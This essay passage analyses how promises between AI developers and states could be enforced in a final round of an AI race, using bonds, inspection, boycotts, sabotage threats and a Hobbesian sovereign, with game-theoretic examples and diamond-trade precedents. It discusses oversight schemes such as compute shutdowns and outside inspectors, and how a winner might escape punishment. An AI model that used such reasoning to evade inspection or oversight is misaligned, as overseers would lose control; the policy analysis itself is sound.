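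Anthropic's new waiting period has a similar weakness. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, although safety work may continue. Two weeks is a short delay at today's pace. But if the model made research ten times faster, waiting two weeks would mean losing 140 days of progress at the old pace, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would mean losing 20 to 30 months. Anthropic would therefore give up more by waiting as the danger the promise guards against grows, and it may find the promise harder to keep. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work.

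The restraint of 2026 is therefore compatible with both accounts of the race. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, even a selfish player cooperates until the end is near, and most experienced players in the laboratory did much the same. If developers thought the final round was years away, we would expect them to behave fairly well now whether or not they meant to defect later. Their behavior once one of them believes it has an AI that can build its own successor would be much better evidence. If that developer kept to its waiting period, and outsiders who could see its computers confirmed it, that would be strong evidence against the final-round account. If it found a reason to make an exception, or its rivals dropped their own limits as soon as they heard the news, the account would look right.

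## What could bind the parties in a final round

A developer that had just built an AI able to design its own successor might keep a promise to wait, out of conscience or fear of the AI. Its rivals would want a stronger guarantee. Since nobody can punish a winner with a decisive advantage, any constraint has to take effect before it gains that advantage, or depend on someone it can't overpower.

### A bond posted in advance

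Each side could post a bond at the start, something valuable that it loses if it cheats. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and d = 0.9, a side that cheats in a round 20 times the usual size gains 40 at once and loses 18 in later rounds, for a net gain of 22. A bond of 22 or more would cancel that gain.

The bond has to be larger if the others might not notice a breach, because a party considering cheating then discounts his possible losses by the chance that he won't be caught. It also has to be larger in a final round, because he has no later rounds to lose.

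| | Others notice every breach | Others notice half of all breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Dealings continue afterwards** | 22 | 62 |
| **Final round** | 40 | 80 |

Few diamond dealers have much cash to spare, so they mostly pledge their reputations. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, calls this a "reputation bond". Its value is the future profit a dealer would lose by cheating, minus whatever he could make up elsewhere. New York's Diamond Dealers Club also requires financial backing where reputation might not be enough. A member who appeals an arbitration award must deposit cash or security to cover it. A dealer from out of town needs a member to introduce him and accept full financial responsibility for what he does on the premises. In family firms, according to Richman, an elder promises to cover any losses that others suffer by dealing with his young relative.

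American cotton merchants also rely heavily on reputation. According to *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein 2001), they often agree on a sale by phone, and written confirmation can take up to ten days. Until then only a merchant's word secures the contract. A bad reputation costs him money even before he loses customers, because three banks finance most of the trade and his reputation strongly affects the interest they charge him.

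Bernstein accepts that a diamond dealer might cheat if a single contract were worth more than his reputation, but she thinks this is unlikely because the largest stones usually go to public auction. Richman is less confident because brokers routinely carry so many stones that one theft could outweigh all their future profits. He thinks family and religion must play a large part in keeping them honest.

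An AI developer could also post a bond, such as the deposit that Tan proposes. A bank holding the deposit could keep it from an ordinary cheat, but a winner that could dominate everybody could take its money back, or might no longer care about money. A better bond would be something the developer needed in order to win. For example, an outside body could control part of the computing power that the developer's best models run on, and switch it off after a breach. The penalty would then take effect before the victory, provided the developer couldn't bypass the control or find other computers.

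Existing fines are far too small to bind a company in a final round. Under the European Union's AI Act, the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose AI model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion would pay at most €1.5 billion. If breaking the rules raised its chance of winning the race by five percentage points, even a fine it was sure to receive would deter it only if the prize was worth less than €30 billion. Investors evidently expect a much bigger prize, since SoftBank alone invested $41 billion in OpenAI in late 2025, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026). A fine of 3% of turnover is still a serious penalty for a company that expects to keep doing business in Europe.

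### Sharing the prize

Rivals have less reason to cheat if the loser also gets something. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. According to the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI's promise to help a rival that is ahead and safe enough is easier to keep than most, because a company that is behind would gain only a modest chance of winning by breaking it. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was safe enough, and if each developer trusts its own AI more than anybody else's, no rival may ever qualify.

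It is also unclear how much the promise still counts. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) listed five principles that guide its work, which Altman had published that spring. Judging by The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, the closest they come to the promise is his remark that OpenAI may at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects on safety before moving forward. That is much weaker than a promise to stop competing, and in the fifth principle OpenAI reserves the right to change course.

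A leader's promise to share its winnings is harder to rely on, because it only has to be kept after the race is over. OpenAI once capped what its investors could earn. Microsoft, for example, could earn at most $100 billion on its first $1 billion. In late 2024 new investors put in $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI moved to a structure without such caps. It did so in October 2025, after agreeing terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and its non-profit foundation now owns about a quarter of the stock. OpenAI didn't break the law, but it gave up the cap long before it had earned enough for the cap to matter.

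Rivals could swap shares before the race ended, so that neither had to rely on a later promise. Suppose two developers each own a quarter of the other. The winner keeps three-quarters of the prize and the loser gets a quarter, so the gap between them is half the prize. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of a winner in each round, cheating was worthwhile if this gap was more than about 87. With the share swap, the prize would have to be more than about 173 for cheating to be worthwhile. Competition authorities might well object, and the shares would be worthless if the winner could ignore the courts.

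Power is also harder to divide than money. If every developer joined the leader, as the charter seems to intend, nobody would have to cut corners to keep up, but no rival would be left to hold the leader to its word. Altman and Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

### Catching a breach before it pays

Some kinds of cheating are so hard to detect that reputation can't prevent them. Suppose a buyer offers $500 a carat for a diamond, and the broker tells the seller the offer was $400 and keeps the difference. Neither the buyer nor the seller would easily find out. By custom, therefore, the buyer seals the stone in an envelope with his terms written on it and signs across the seal. The seller can read the real price, and the buyer can tell if anybody has opened the envelope to show the stone to someone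 else.

An agreement between AI developers would need an equivalent of the signed seal for computers and training runs, and inspectors would have to act quickly. Suppose a developer needs six months to turn a secret breach into a decisive lead, and inspectors have a 20% chance of noticing the breach each month. The developer would escape detection 26% of the time (0.8⁶). If AI made research ten times faster, the developer would need only about 18 days, and inspectors working at the same speed would miss the breach 87% of the time. Inspectors could use AI to read records faster, but they would still need physical access to the building.

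A limited form of inspection has already begun. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site, discussions with employees, and procedures for settling disputes and publishing results. Checking whether a company has broken an agreement with its rivals is a different job, but people with good access would have a better chance of noticing a large secret training run.

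A company can expel inspectors who are there only with its permission. Expelling them would at least warn everybody else, but the warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years to prevent the test and failed.

### Punishment by many parties

A group can sometimes deter a cheat whom no member could deter alone. Suppose a seller charges each of two buyers 10 a month in advance and spends 6 on filling each order. He can save 6 by skimping on one order. If only the cheated buyer stays away the next month, the seller loses a profit of 4, which is worth 3.6 to him at a discount factor of d = 0.9, so skimping pays. If both buyers stay away, he loses 7.2, which is more than he saves.

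The other buyer needs a reason to give up a month's trade over somebody else's order. One reason is that if she keeps buying, the seller will conclude that she won't support future boycotts and will start skimping on her orders too. The buyers also have to agree on what counts as skimping. A body they both respect, such as a merchants' guild, can settle that with public rulings, even if it can't enforce them.

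Both trades that Bernstein studied have bodies of this kind. Cotton associations have sent out circulars naming traders who refused to honour arbitration awards. The world federation of diamond exchanges, which had twenty members when Bernstein wrote, requires each exchange to enforce the others' awards as far as local law allows. A dealer who defies an award from one exchange can therefore face enforcement at all of them.

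But traders won't shun somebody whose services they want. In the early 1980s the New York club expelled Martin Rapaport, supposedly for insulting the industry in the press. According to Bernstein, the real reason was his weekly list of diamond prices, which the club opposed. The club asked a Jewish court to bar him from the religious community until he stopped publishing it. Rapaport fought the expulsion in court, settled and returned to the club, where he later became an arbitrator. He hadn't cheated anyone, and dealers found his list useful. It became a fixture of the trade.

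A boycott of a reckless AI developer could be powerful because the industry depends on a few suppliers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. If chip makers, cloud companies and governments refused to deal with a developer that had crossed an agreed limit, it would struggle to grow. But it could keep using the chips it already had, and customers who wanted the forbidden model might keep dealing with its maker, much as the dealers did with Rapaport.

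A final round also removes the buyer's reason for joining the boycott, since she has no future orders to protect. Suppliers and governments might still act because they feared domination, but each would prefer that the others make the sacrifice, and the developer likely to win could offer any of them a share of the prize for changing sides. If the boycott depended on one supplier, the developer would need to win over only that one.

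A punishment that is too severe can also remove a party's reason to comply. The diamond club's arbitrators suspend members more often than they expel them, because a dealer who has lost his membership may feel free to attack the club in court. Similarly, a developer that had committed a small breach and expected total ruin for it would have nothing to lose by racing to the end. A temporary limit on its computing power would leave it with a reason to stop.

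### The threat of sabotage

States don't need a neutral party to hold their bonds if each can destroy something the other values. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a system of deterrence in which each country's data centres are effectively hostages, because its rivals can attack them if it bids for dominance.

A state will carry out this threat only if doing nothing looks worse. Suppose being dominated would mean a loss of 100, and sabotage would certainly work but carry an average loss of 20 from the risk of war. The state should sabotage its rival only if it thinks the rival's bid has more than a 20% chance of success. If sabotage works only half the time, the threshold is 40%. A careful rival could advance in small steps that never seemed to justify a war, until its AI could protect its data centres.

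States may also attack by mistake. Suppose a rival makes a real bid for dominance in one year out of 20. Intelligence agencies detect 90% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Only about a third of their alarms would be genuine, so a state that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking an innocent rival. A state that knew this might hesitate even when the alarm was real. By reducing false alarms, inspection would make the threat safer and more believable.

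Past attacks on weapons programmes have had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but some historians think the attack drove Saddam Hussein to start a larger secret programme. Secrecy would be a particular problem for AI, since a state could spread its computers over many sites or bury them. It might do so innocently, to protect them from thieves and terrorists. But a rival would still lose the computers as a hostage, so an agreement would have to limit such protection.

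Despite these faults, the threat of sabotage has the important advantage in a contest between states that it requires no outside enforcer and no trust between them. It can delay the point at which a winner is beyond punishment, though it can't make anyone want to cooperate.

### A single authority

All these remedies would work better if somebody more powerful than the competitors backed them. Hobbes's sovereign could hold the bonds, send inspectors wherever it liked and close a data centre without starting a war. It could also give competitors in a stag hunt the assurance they need to hold back.

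Hobbes admitted that subjects might suffer from their sovereign's passions, but he thought civil war was much worse. If an AI race has a substantial chance of killing everybody, his argument for a sovereign is stronger now than it was in 1651.

American companies already have a sovereign. Congress could impose the same limits on all of them, and courts could punish any that cheated, as long as Congress acted before one of them became more powerful than the government. But the government might not want to slow them down while it was competing with China.

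John Locke gave the classic reply to Hobbes in the second of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). In Hobbes's account, people make their agreement with one another and not with the ruler, so the ruler has no agreement to break. Locke objected that an absolute ruler and his subjects have no judge between them, so they remain in the lawless condition the subjects were trying to escape. Anyone who accepts such a ruler, he wrote, takes care to avoid polecats and foxes but thinks it "safety, to be devoured by lions". He thought it much worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than of 100,000 separate men.

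Founding an absolute government is itself a final round. People can bargain with a would-be ruler until they hand over power, but afterwards they can't punish him for breaking his word.

Locke's answer was a government that the people could remove if it betrayed their trust. English public finance suggests that this power can matter a great deal. In 1672 the Crown suspended repayments to the London goldsmiths who had lent it money, and they could do little about it. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and had shown it could replace a king. Investors soon lent the government many times as much as before.

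Locke's solution requires the people to be stronger than the government when they act together, and they might not be if the government controlled the most capable AI. An authority that could only inspect and shut down projects, without building any AI of its own, would be less dangerous. Several countries could also share control of the authority so that none could use it alone, but then a country that cheated might be able to block its own punishment.

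The United Nations Security Council cannot bind the United States or China against its will, because each can veto the Council's resolutions. No other body can force either of them to do anything important. The United States refused to comply when the International Court of Justice ruled against it over Nicaragua in 1986, and China rejected a tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea in 2016. Neither suffered much for it. Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons always pointed at each other, but he did not propose a sovereign over them.

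Conquest can't currently produce a sovereign over both countries, because each could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Creating one by agreement would require both to give up the means of resisting it, and neither would want to do so first. In 1946, when the United States was the only nuclear power, it proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work and inspect every country, with no veto over punishments. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

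The United States and China could have the same argument about AI. One advantage they have over the negotiators of 1946 is that neither would have to surrender a monopoly, because neither has won the race yet.
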